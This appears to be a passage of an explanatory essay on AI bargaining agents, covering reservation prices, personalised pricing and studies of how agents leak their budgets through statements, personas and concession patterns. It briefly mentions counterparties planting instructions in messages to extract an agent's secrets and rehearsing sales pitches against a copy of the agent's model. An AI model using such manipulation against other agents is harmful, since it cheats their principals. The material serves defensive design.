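# How AI agents should bargain with counterparties who model their beliefs and values

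## What changes when the other side can estimate what an agent will accept

An AI bargaining agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that buys, sells or trades for a person or organisation, called its principal. The counterparty is the human or software on the other side of the deal. Such agents already close real sales. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office market in which 69 of the AI company's employees each had an agent trade their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

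A seller who knows the most a buyer would pay can ask for nearly that much. Sellers have always guessed at this figure from a buyer's manner and hesitation. When the buyer is an AI agent, they can often estimate it more accurately, and they can estimate what the agent believes about the goods as well as how much it wants them. How the agent should respond depends on what the counterparty gains from the estimate, which economics can describe fairly precisely.

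### The price at which an agent walks away

In the simplest trade, one seller has a single item to sell to one buyer. Economists describe this trade by the item's value to the buyer, v, and its cost to the seller, c. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version. Each side's utility measures how good the outcome is for them, here in money. If they trade at price p, the buyer's utility is v − p and the seller's is p − c. If they do not trade, both get zero. The two utilities from a trade add up to v − c at any price, so the price only determines how the two sides split that total.

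A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. In this simple case, the buyer's reservation price is v, which economists also call willingness to pay, and the seller's is c. A party's surplus is how much better the deal price is for it than its reservation price, and the total surplus is the sum of the two parties' surpluses.

Buyers seldom know v for certain. Suppose a used server is worth 100 to a buyer if it is sound and 20 if it is faulty, and the buyer cannot test it before paying. If the buyer's credence that the server is sound (the probability it assigns to this) is 0.75, the server is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 on average. A buyer that cares only about the average will pay up to 80, while a more cautious buyer would stop lower. For a buyer that cares only about the average and has credence q, the reservation price is 20 + 80q. This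 price depends on both beliefs and values, so the price alone does not show how much each contributed. A buyer who was certain the server was sound, but had only 80 worth of use for it, would also pay up to 80.

The reservation price also depends on the outside option, which is whatever a party gets if this deal falls through. The example so far has assumed that this is nothing. If buying another dealer's server would leave the buyer a surplus of 15, the buyer should refuse to pay more than 65 for this one. This limit also depends on the buyer's beliefs, because it can only weigh the alternatives it thinks it has.

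Now suppose the seller knows that the buyer's limit is 80, and there is no rival dealer. The seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 79. Accepting leaves the buyer with 1 and refusing leaves it with nothing, so it accepts. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, treat accepting any price below the value and refusing any price above it as the buyer's best rule, whatever the seller knows. If the seller could have sold the server elsewhere for 30, the total surplus is 50, and the seller has taken 49 of it.

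Knowledge alone does not produce so lopsided a split. The seller also needs the last word. Suppose instead that the two sides take turns making offers, and that each counts a gain one round later as worth only a fraction δ of the same gain now. When both reservation prices are common knowledge and the seller moves first, a result of the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, which Deng and colleagues restate, gives the price

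p = c + (v − c) × (1 − δ_buyer) / (1 − δ_seller × δ_buyer).

If both fractions are 0.9, the server sells for about 56, close to an even split, even though the seller knows everything. If the buyer's fraction is zero, the price rises to the full 80, because a buyer that gives no weight to later rounds in effect treats every offer as take-it-or-leave-it.

### One price for everybody, or a price for each buyer

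The same arithmetic applies to a whole market. Suppose a seller has no production cost and faces many potential buyers, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the seller cannot tell them apart, it has to post one price. At a price p, a share (100 − p)/100 of them will buy, so the seller earns p(100 − p)/100 per potential buyer, which is highest at p = 50. Half of them buy at that price. Their values average 75, so they keep 25 each on average, or 12.5 when averaged over everybody. A seller who can see each buyer's value can charge that amount, or slightly less to be sure of the sale.

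| Average per buyer in the population | Seller's surplus | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| A price equal to each buyer's value | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The total grows because buyers with values below 50, whom the single price shut out, now get the product. They gain nothing, since they pay all that it is worth to them. A buyer with a value of 90 drops from a surplus of 40 to zero. Economists call that 40 an information rent because the buyer kept it only while the seller couldn't tell that buyer apart from the others. Partial knowledge on the seller's side can lead to many other outcomes, and Bergemann and colleagues prove that some kinds leave buyers better off than ignorance does.

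Personalised pricing means setting each buyer's price by an estimate of that buyer's reservation price. According to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Discussion on Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018), the estimate comes from the consumer's personal characteristics and conduct. The practice predates AI agents. Bar-Gill's *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019) cites work by Aniko Hannak's team, which examined data from 300 consumers on sixteen shopping sites and found personalisation on nine, in some cases with price changes of hundreds of dollars.

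A seller with no data about a buyer can learn about it through screening, which means choosing offers so that the responses reveal what kind of party is responding. In the market above, a seller might ask 70 and then 40. If the buyer accepts every price below its value, refusing 70 and accepting 40 shows that its value lies between the two, and the seller can open higher next time. Language models already do this. In tests reported in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers opened far above cost and lowered their prices in measured steps over several rounds, so that different buyers paid different prices. Buyers that made quick, uniform concessions immediately revealed their willingness to pay.

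### Three uses of a model of the agent

A counterparty with a good model of an agent can take the surplus, trade on the agent's errors, or change its beliefs.

The seller who asks 79 for the server is taking the surplus, even though the buyer may be reasoning correctly. The buyer's credence of 0.75 may be exactly right, and it still gains an average of 1 per purchase. A better judge of servers would do no better. But the harm is limited, because a buyer that never pays more than a correct reservation price cannot expect to lose money, however much the counterparty knows.

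Trading on errors removes that limit. Suppose half of all servers of this make and age are faulty, and the seller knows this, but the buyer's credence that a server is sound is still 0.75. The server is worth 60 on average, but the buyer pays 79 and so loses 19 per purchase. Bar-Gill illustrates the difference for human consumers with two people who would get the same benefit from each visit to a health club and who will both go once a month at most. One of them knows this, but the other expects to go every week and will pay much more for membership. Bar-Gill argues that consumers gain nothing when the price tracks what they want, but actually lose when it tracks their mistakes. Some of these sales also waste resources, because the product costs more to make than it is worth to the buyer.

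Errors in the opposite direction are just as useful to a counterparty. If an agent owns the server and puts the probability that it is sound at 0.25 when 0.5 is right, the agent will sell a machine worth 60 for anything above 40. The counterparty buys or sells depending on which the mistake makes profitable. A counterparty can also exploit a flaw in how an agent bargains, such as a habit of splitting every difference. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *policy exploitation* for cases where one agent finds a flaw in another and builds a strategy around it, which is easiest when the exploiting agent is the more capable of the two.

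A counterparty that finds no error to exploit in the agent's beliefs can try to create one. Since the buyer's limit is 20 + 80q, every percentage point of credence is worth 0.80 to a seller who prices at the limit, and a message that raises the credence from 0.75 to 0.9 raises the limit from 80 to 92. A message can also raise the limit without describing the goods. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018), a note to the OECD from the European consumer organisation BEUC, gives the example of shop notices such as "3 other customers are viewing this offer", which play on the fear of missing out. If the buyer could turn to a rival dealer, falsely telling it that the rival has sold out raises its limit from 65 to 80. Some persuasive messages are true. A genuine inspection report also raises the credence, and the buyer that heeds it pays more for something it has good reason to value more.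 An agent that ignored every message would be safe from deception, but it would also lose the information in such reports.

The division matters because the defences differ. Trading on errors and changing beliefs both work through the agent's credences, so the agent can reduce its losses by keeping its credences accurate and being careful about whose claims change them. Neither defence helps against a counterparty that takes the surplus, because that doesn't depend on the agent making an error. The agent instead has to keep its reservation price hidden, find a competing offer, or be prepared to turn down a deal that would have left it slightly better off. A principal who sees only that the agent paid 79 cannot tell whether the counterparty took the surplus on a fair gamble or sold the agent a bad one.

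### Why software agents are a special case

Human buyers face the same three dangers, but a dealer meets most buyers only a few times. A software agent will answer as often as anyone asks. In *The Coasean Singularity*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that such an agent is limited by computing power, while a person is limited by time, so the agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer. Under Rubinstein's formula, that patience gets the agent a better deal. But a counterparty can also observe much more, because a hundred probing offers from accounts that look unrelated may all reach the same agent, which may keep answering them without noticing the pattern.

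Software is also easy to copy. Nearly all of today's agents run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a limited number of firms train and many others build on. A seller may therefore be able to learn how a buyer's agent behaves without approaching it. The seller can rent the same underlying model, give it plausible instructions and a budget of 80, try a thousand sales pitches on it overnight, then repeat the test with a budget of 60 and compare the results. The rehearsal is imperfect because the real agent's private instructions will differ. But a weakness in the shared model may turn up in every agent that runs on it, so finding it is worth far more effort than finding the weakness of one human buyer. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow, much as the incentive to game search rankings did.

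Researchers have already built tools for such rehearsals. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a negotiating agent uses a second model to simulate its opponent from the history of their offers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating models, requires each model to give a numerical estimate of the counterpart's reservation price. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a separate model estimates a buyer's limit from the transcript alone. In economic theory, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses equilibria in which each agent acts on a prediction of how the others will act.

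It is less clear whether language models can profit from such estimates. Deng and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over an item that cost the seller 1,000, with instructions to close quickly. The seller moved first. When each side knew the other's limit and the possible gains were large, the seller took about 78 percent of the total surplus. When the seller no longer knew the buyer's limit but the buyer still knew the seller's, the seller's share fell to about half.

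Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a different result in negotiations over a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. They gave some sellers a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. These sellers understood the priorities early and correctly, as their written reasoning showed, but did slightly worse than sellers without the list because they tended to accommodate the buyer. The final terms followed the first price proposed more closely than anything either side valued.

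The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A list of priorities is harder to profit from than a walk-away price, because using it takes several well-judged exchanges. Cosentino and colleagues also used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind current models. Still, the clumsiness of those models should not reassure an agent's designer much, because a seller with an estimate of the buyer's limit can use an ordinary pricing program to ask for a little less.

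An agent often has to act without consulting its principal, whereas an employee who gets a strange offer can telephone the office. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) modelled the arrangement that many principals would find more convenient, in which the buyer's agent gets a budget and the authority to close, and negotiates alone. Agents with generous budgets settled more readily. Each question to the principal reduces the effort the agent saves, so Shahidi and colleagues count knowing when to defer among the central problems of agent design.

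The agents in Project Deal never checked back with their humans, which Anthropic says is not how agents should operate in the real world. In parallel runs of that market, some participants had a strong model as their agent and others a weak one. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the strong model sold it and $38 when the weak one did. Anthropic did not establish how the stronger agents got better prices. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the strong model's deals 4.05 on average and the weak model's 4.06, so the people who lost money by having a weaker agent had not noticed.

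## Finding and closing the channels through which an agent's valuation leaks

A buyer's limit of 80 protects the buyer only while the seller doesn't know it. A private valuation leaks when it reaches the counterparty without a decision to disclose it. An agent can leak its limit by stating it, by shopping the way its principal would, or by raising its offers in a pattern the counterparty can read. The limit can also leak through records of how the agent, or others like it, bargained elsewhere. Closing one of these channels does little to close the others, so an agent that never states its budget may still reveal the budget's rough size by haggling over ten dollars.

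### Stating the limit

An agent leaks its valuation most directly by telling the seller its budget. Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyer agents not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", but many revealed it when a seller asked early in the conversation. The sellers then built their offers around that figure, even when it was above the list price, and some buyers accepted without objecting. The researchers found this pattern by reading a sample of the dialogues and don't report how often it occurred. The buyers that paid more than the list price ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, while buyers running on o3 and GPT-4.1 did not overpay. The wording of the instruction may have contributed to the leaks, since a model can easily decide that answering a direct question is necessary.

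Stricter confidentiality instructions reduce leaks only a little. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks in which three to seven agents had to agree on something, such as how to divide a budget, while each held private facts. In one condition, the agents had to work out which facts were sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed what they must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing it. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged which private facts a reader could infer.

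| Share of private facts leaked | Not told what was secret | Told what was secret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1 percent as GPT-5's rate despite explicit instructions, but the detailed results put that rate at 25.0 percent.

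Most of the leaks were hints. Under explicit instructions, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5 percent of the private facts and partly disclosed another 20 percent. A simple purchase would probably produce fewer leaks, because in these tasks the private facts were relevant to the solution and an agent often could not argue its case without touching on them. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, hints are hard to catch with the obvious technical fix, a filter on outgoing messages, because a filter that blocks "80" will let through "we could stretch a little further".

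Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit. The benchmark's counterparty is scripted to offer exactly that limit once the agent discloses it, and then to hold. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could reach, a careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. The same agent with one added sentence stating its limit averaged 0.00. The zero follows from the script, so it shows the loss against a counterparty that makes perfect use of the disclosure. Real models vary in how they use such information. When Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, gave both sides the exact values, copies of Grok 4.7 reached lopsided bargains while copies of Claude Opus 5.5 split the gains evenly.

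Liu also tested 17 open-weight language models as agents. The worst disclosed its limit in 80 percent of episodes and the best in 2 percent. Liu tried extra prompting and a guard written in code on one model. Neither did much to raise the share of episodes that the agent handled properly. This score covers the outcome and the agent's authority as well as its discretion.

The surest defence is to withhold the limit from the negotiating model. A small separate program can hold the limit of 80 and check each deal before the agent closes it, while the model works from a lower figure, such as 65. Even if a counterparty plants instructions in its messages to extract secrets, the model cannot reveal a number it does not have.

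The lower figure should also make the agent bargain harder, since buyers with generous budgets settle more readily. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. A seller can notice that an agent settles readily even if the agent never mentions its budget. The drawback is that if the seller will not go below 72, the agent has to ask for a higher limit, and the seller can learn from the pause and the higher offer that follows.

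### Shopping in character

Many people will not give their agent a dollar figure. They will say, for example, that they are a student who needs headphones for the library, and expect the agent to work out the rest. *When Agents Shop for You* tested how much a description like this reveals. The two researchers wrote six customer profiles, from a graduate student to a serious audiophile, and assigned each a target willingness to pay of $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. The buyer agent saw the profile but not the target. In a comparison condition, it saw only the dollar figure and was strictly instructed to keep it confidential.

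Each buyer then talked for up to four turns with a seller agent, which stocked five models of headphones at about $50 to $400 and was instructed not to bring up budgets. There were 60 dialogues for each target in each condition, or 720 in all. A separate model read each transcript, without seeing the seller's catalogue, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

The main measure is the slope of the estimates against the targets, which is how many dollars the average estimate rises when the target rises by $1. The slope was 1.00 for the profiles and 0.21 for the confidential budgets. The average estimate was $510 for agents shopping for the $500 audiophile, but only $222 for agents with a confidential budget of $500. Individual estimates were rougher. Those for the profiles missed the target by $48 on average, and 58 percent came within 25 percent of the target.

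To test whether the reader was just applying a stereotype when a buyer mentioned, say, being a student, the researchers had a model delete references to occupation, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcripts. The slope only fell to 0.93, and the transcripts still showed how the buyer shopped. The student's agent weighed at length whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about frequency response and did not object to a price of $399.99. The deletion was imperfect, since one sample opening still asks for something "reasonably priced", but it was meant to leave reactions to prices in place. In another check, the researchers removed all financial language from the profiles before the buyer saw them, and the slope was 0.85.

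The customer profiles were fictional, and the researchers set each "true" limit by their own idea of what such a person would pay. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played buyer, seller and reader. The slope of 1.00 therefore shows that an agent faithfully conveys what type of customer it is shopping for, but not how well that type predicts a real customer's limit. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that it predicts the limit well, because three profiles that all had a target of $300 drew average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

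The paper proposes three remedies, all untested. One is an anonymising intermediary, which turns the profile into a generic request before the agent that deals with the seller sees it. The confidential-budget condition, where the agent had no profile, suggests roughly what a complete rewrite could achieve, and the slope of 0.85 shows how little a light edit does. But an agent that knows nothing about its principal's long study sessions cannot judge whether softer padding is worth $40. The intermediary could pass on the need for eight hours of comfort without mentioning that the principal is a student. Even then, some needs, such as support for lossless audio, suggest a customer who will pay a lot.

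Another proposal is to rotate personas between sessions so that the seller cannot build a consistent picture of the buyer. But an agent shopping under a persona may choose what that persona would want instead of what the principal wants. A persona richer than the principal could also attract higher quotes. Rotation therefore seems best suited to collecting quotes on a product that the principal has already chosen.

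The last proposal pools many buyers' requests so that no seller can connect a transcript to a particular person. This keeps a seller from using a customer's history, but the customer loses any advice or loyalty discount that depends on it. Pooling gives much less protection against what a buyer reveals in the current conversation, because the seller can use that to set a price without knowing who the buyer is.

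A more practical version of the intermediary splits the job between two agents. One knows the principal well and picks the headphones from public catalogues and reviews, where no seller can watch it deliberate. The other buys them, knowing only the chosen product and a price ceiling. The seller can still infer something from the choice of product. The method also depends on public information, so it would not help much with a one-off item like a used server.

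Limiting what the agent knows also helps because an agent can respond to its principal's wealth even when the seller does nothing to prompt it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) sent 13 models identical requests for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes on behalf of 32 invented users. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference on flights was $198. When the researchers blocked access to financial data, the flight gaps fell below about $20, but blocking data on employment or neighbourhood generally left them in place. Asking for the cheapest flight did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights costing $208 more to wealthy users. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models.

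The result for financial data is probably too encouraging. The researchers combined wealth, job and neighbourhood in every possible way, so their invented users' jobs carried no information about wealth. Real people's jobs do, and the headphone experiment suggests that agents convey it. A dollar ceiling set below the true limit is more dependable protection.

### Reading the limit from the offers

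An agent that discloses nothing and shops anonymously still has to make offers. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) built a system that attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each offer. This cryptographic certificate shows that the offer lies within the principal's limits without revealing them. Roy and Singh acknowledge that the agent's behaviour can still give the limits away. A quick reply suggests that the terms were acceptable, and concessions that start large and then shrink suggest that the limit is close. Software can easily hide the timing by waiting a fixed interval before every reply, but the pattern of concessions is harder to disguise.

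Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, starts from a simple concession rule. An agent with private limit θ opens at o_1 and has T rounds. In round t it offers

o_t = o_1 + (θ − o_1) × (t/T)^α,

where a higher α means that it concedes later. Suppose the server buyer, whose limit is 80, starts from 40, with four rounds and α = 1. Its offers are 50, 60, 70 and 80. A seller who knows the deadline and the rule needs only the first two to see where the sequence ends.

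Rani's remedy is to add random noise to each offer, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

σ_t = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β.

The noise is largest at the start and fades as the deadline approaches, at a rate set by β. If the noisy offer exceeds the agent's limit, the agent offers the limit instead.

To test this, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three standard prediction programs to recover the limit from the agent's behaviour. A guess counted as correct if it was off by less than 5 percent of the range, or about $300. Guessing the middle of the range every time would be right about 10 percent of the time. The programs were right 82 to 83 percent of the time against the plain rule and 33 to 40 percent of the time against the noisy one. With the noisy rule, the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 97.0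 to 90.4 percent, and reaching a deal took about 43 percent longer.

The noise also seems to have made the deals worse, although the paper reports a slight improvement. The paper measures the agent's success as the final price divided by the agent's limit, and this ratio rose from 0.890 to 0.908. A higher ratio means that a buyer paid more, so the buyer's surplus on an average deal shrank from 11.0 to 9.2 percent of its limit. If the ratios cover completed deals only, and a failed negotiation counts as zero surplus, the average surplus fell from 10.7 to 8.3 percent of the limit, a loss of more than a fifth. We don't know whether the privacy was worth that loss, because the programs that guessed the limit only observed, and no simulated seller used their guesses to set a price.

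Rani also offers a formal guarantee based on differential privacy, a standard from statistics for limiting what published results reveal about the data behind them. Here the private datum is the limit, and the published result is the sequence of offers. Take two limits, θ and θ′, that differ by no more than Δ, and let S be any set of possible offer sequences. A bargaining rule M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

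Pr[M(θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(θ′) ∈ S] + δ.

This δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the discount fraction in Rubinstein's formula. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no sequence of offers is more than about 1.11 times as likely under one limit as under the other, so seeing the offers hardly helps a seller tell the two limits apart. The guarantee is appealing because it holds however clever the seller's method is, but it weakens exponentially as ε grows, and every round adds to the total ε.

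Under Rani's rule, the noise is zero in the last round (t = T), so the final offer is exactly the limit and ε is infinite. The experiments, which ran for three rounds, avoided this by never letting σ fall below 0.05. The paper sets Δ to 1 and computes ε for each round as Δ/σ, so the last round alone can have an ε of 20. The guarantee would then allow a sequence to be e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely under one limit as under another, which is practically no protection. Rani acknowledges that the total ε may be large, and relies on the measured accuracy of the guessing programs to show that the method works.

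Capping noisy offers at the agent's private limit also leaks that limit. The proof assumes a public ceiling, but in the experiments the agent capped its offers at the private limit. In the last round the offer before noise equals the limit, so about half the time the noise pushes it over and the agent offers exactly the limit. Most of the other last-round offers fall just short of it. If offers and limits share a scale, a seller who took the last-round offer to be the limit would be correct, by Rani's standard, about 84 percent of the time. The trained programs did worse, perhaps because many negotiations presumably end earlier. Rani recommends a public ceiling for real use, but with the same concession rule, about half of the last-round offers would exceed what the principal is willing to pay.

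The measured accuracy may understate what a real seller could learn. Rani trained the main guessing programs on the plain rule and then tested them on the noisy one, so some of their errors arose only because they were out of date. A further test used a program that adapted to the noisy rule. It was right 34.1 percent of the time, against 32.5 percent for the unadapted program of the same type. The small difference is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the noise hides information within a single negotiation. Even so, 34 percent is more than three times the accuracy of blind guessing, and the adapted program only observed, whereas a real seller can choose its offers to draw out informative replies. A seller may also meet the agent repeatedly and average out the noise if it is independent each time. Over 25 negotiations with the same limit, averaging reduces noise of 0.25 to 0.05.

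All of the data came from Rani's formula, which includes the limit as an explicit term. The 82 to 83 percent therefore measures how well the limit can be read from that formula's output, and a language model's haggling may reveal more or less.

An agent can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping its limit out of the concession rule. The server buyer could raise its offers towards a public reference price, such as a going rate of 65, and use its limit only to decide whether a deal is allowed. Every buyer with a limit above 65 would then make the same offers, so a counterparty couldn't use the offers to tell these buyers apart. The agent would lose deals that were possible only between 65 and 80, unless it departed from its offer schedule to get them. Its decisions to accept or refuse would still reveal something about its limit. Occasionally refusing at random could make them less informative,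 but the agent would lose some deals.

### Records of other negotiations

A counterparty may have a good estimate of an agent's valuation before the first offer. Srivastava and Aqlan (*Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, 2026) entered a rule-based agent in a competition where programs and people played economic games, including one in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. To replay logged games with different versions of their agent, they needed to predict how opponents would have answered offers they never received.

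Srivastava and Aqlan assumed that each opponent had one threshold per game and accepted any share above it. If an opponent refused 35 percent of the money and later took 45 percent, its threshold had to be between those two shares. Of the 19,454 opponents that both accepted and refused offers, 93.1 percent behaved consistently with a single threshold. The researchers then used tens of thousands of these intervals to fit a statistical model that predicts the threshold from facts such as the type of opponent and the cost of delay.

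Opponents' thresholds depended heavily on how much they lost by waiting. In one configuration of the game, an opponent that lost nothing by waiting had a median threshold of 51 to 52 percent of the money, while one whose gains shrank by a fifth each round had a median of 28 percent. The fitted spread around these medians was narrow. For the impatient opponent, it implies that an offer of 39 percent would succeed about nine times in ten.

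Any positive share in this game is better than nothing, so these thresholds are not reservation prices. They describe only how opponents tend to behave, which is all a proposer needs to know. The model is least reliable just below an even split, where many opponents have a sharp cutoff. Srivastava and Aqlan used the model only for replays, but their live agent kept records on individual opponents it had met by name in at least 25 games.

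An agent cannot defend against this kind of estimate by being discreet in the current negotiation. Using a different account name with each counterparty would stop sellers from looking up its past behaviour by name, but the agent would also lose any reputation it had earned. Sellers could still make an estimate from the type of agent and the situation, even if they had never met the agent. To defeat that estimate, the agent needs an acceptance rule that is unusual for agents of its type. Principals can also ask for contracts or marketplace rules that stop sellers from keeping and sharing logs, but compliance would be hard to check.

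### A leakage audit

Anyone who deploys an agent can test it for leaks by having a separate model guess the agent's limit from transcripts and measuring how far off the guesses are. The headphone experiment provides most of the design for this test.

1. Choose a realistic range of limits and run many negotiations at each one, with the same instructions, profile and tools that the agent will have in use. The headphone experiment ran 60. Pair some profiles with several different limits, to separate what the profile gives away from what the number does.
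2. Save only what a seller would see, which includes the timing of replies. Keep the true limits in separate files that the guessing model cannot open.
3. Give the guessing model whatever a real seller would have. The headphone experiment withheld the catalogue, but an audit should include it. Ask for an estimate in dollars.
4. Use some of the transcripts to correct any consistent bias in the estimates, then measure the average error on the others.
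5. Compare that error with the error of the best guess that uses no transcript.

The last comparison shows how large the error would be if nothing leaked. For the six targets in the headphone experiment, always guessing $175 would give an average error of $117. The guessing model's average error was $92 for the confidential budgets, so even those leaked a little, and $48 for the profiles.

The correction for bias matters because a raw error can make a leaky agent look safe. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the profile transcripts, the average error rose to $331, far worse than a blind guess. The average estimates were much too high, at $1,390 for the audiophile, but they still ranked the six profiles correctly. A seller with a record of past sales could easily rescale them.

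The audit should also include a seller that asks for the budget outright and chooses its offers to learn more, and a guessing model that sees several transcripts from the same principal. After any change to the agent, the guessing model needs examples of the new behaviour, or the audit will repeat the weakness of Rani's main test. If the agent does leak, deleting one kind of information at a time (stated numbers, personal details, reactions to prices, reply times) from the transcripts will help show which channel is responsible.

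The auditor should report completed deals and surplus next to the error, since an agent can keep its limit private by never reaching agreement. In 97 percent of scenarios in Liu's benchmark, the counterparty walked away from a rule-based agent that never conceded.

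## Deciding what to reveal

In the market where buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a seller who cannot tell buyers apart charges 50, so a buyer with a value of 40 doesn't buy. That buyer would do better if the seller knew roughly what it could pay, so an agent that reveals nothing about its principal's value can miss some good deals.

### How much the seller knows

Suppose the seller learns only whether each buyer's value is above or below 50. It keeps charging 50 to the buyers above, because they were the only ones buying before and 50 is still the price that earns the most from them. It offers the others 25, and half of them accept. The seller's profit per buyer in the population rises from 25 to 31.25. The buyers' average surplus also rises, from 12.5 to 15.625, because nobody pays more than before and a quarter of the population buys for the first time.

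The buyers' gain soon reverses as the seller learns their values more precisely. A seller who knows which quarter of the range a buyer's value falls in will charge buyers in the top quarter 75 instead of 50.

| What the seller knows about each value | Seller's surplus | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Above or below 50 | 31.25 | 15.63 | 46.88 |
| Which quarter of the range | 39.06 | 10.16 | 49.22 |
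| Which tenth of the range | 45.25 | 4.63 | 49.88 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Splitting the upper half hurts buyers because everyone in it was already buying at 50, so the seller uses the extra knowledge only to raise prices. Buyers do benefit, up to a point, from splitting the lower half, because some people who were priced out at 50 can now buy.

Bergemann and colleagues proved that, depending on what the seller knows, surplus can be divided in any way within three limits. In this market, the seller must get at least 25, since it can always ignore what it knows and charge 50. The buyers must get at least zero, since they can refuse to buy. Together they can get at most 50. The buyers' average surplus can therefore be anything from 0 to 25, even if the seller earns no more than it would by ignoring what it knows.

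Their example, in which the values 1 to 5 are equally common, shows how buyers can get the best of these outcomes. With 15 buyers at each value, the seller's best single price is 3, which earns the seller 135 and leaves the buyers a total surplus of 45. Now suppose someone who knows all the values sorts the buyers into three groups, and the seller learns only which group each buyer is in.

| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Price |
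|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In group A the seller can earn at most 27, either by charging 1 to everybody or by charging 3 to the nine buyers who would pay it. In group B, prices of 2 and 3 tie for the highest earnings. If the seller chooses the lower price in each group, everybody buys. The seller still earns 135, and the buyers' surplus doubles to 90.

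No agent can achieve this through its own disclosures. A buyer with a value of 5 pays 1 in group A and 3 in group C, so a buyer in group C has reason to pose as a member of group A. Bergemann and colleagues point out that buyers would have reason to misreport their values even to an intermediary working for their benefit.

Buyers' prospects are worse when a seller can also vary what it sells, as the headphone seller with five models could. *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination* (Haghpanah and Siegel, 2021) shows that buyers can count on capturing the whole gain from the seller's knowledge only when the seller's most profitable choice is to offer just its best product. *Screening and Segmenting* (Bergemann, Heumann and Wang, 2024) studies a seller that adjusts both quality and price. It finds that, under mild conditions, every way of dividing the market into groups harms buyers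 if demand is sufficiently more responsive to price than supply is.

### Personalised prices in practice

Real sellers choose their data to raise profit, and the best field evidence suggests that buyers as a whole lose. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website whose customers are businesses. The company quoted new customers randomly chosen monthly prices. The researchers then used the details nearly 8,000 of them gave at registration, such as location and staff benefits, to estimate how each would respond to price.

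Compared with the best single price, $327, personalised prices would raise the company's expected profit by 19 percent and lower the customers' total surplus by 25 percent. 63 percent of customers would get a price below $327. The losses would fall on the others, which tended to be larger companies and faced prices as high as $6,292. With prices capped at $499, the company would still gain 8 percent, and the customers' loss would shrink to 2 percent. The researchers charged new customers the capped prices in a second experiment, and revenue was close to the prediction.

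The 63 percent figure makes personalised pricing look better than it was, because ZipRecruiter had been charging everyone $99 and every personalised price was higher. Most customers paid less only compared with a price of $327, which the company did not adopt. It chose $249 instead, and compared with that price, the capped personalised prices lowered customers' surplus by 11 percent.

Dubé and Misra also recalculated the prices for 62 combinations of the registration data. All of them left customers with less total surplus than the single price of $327, but customers were not always better off when the seller had less data. Prices based only on staff benefits left them worse off than prices that also used the type of company and the number of vacancies. An agent therefore cannot assume that withholding one more fact will get it a better price.

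A study of ride-hailing summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* found a similar pattern. The platform's profit rose by about 8 percent and riders' total surplus fell by 2 to 3 percent, but 62.5 percent of riders were better off.

### Proving something about a value

A buyer's agent could choose what to disclose based on how it would affect the price. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) analyzes what happens when buyers can either prove facts about how much they value a product or stay silent, and the seller draws conclusions from silence.

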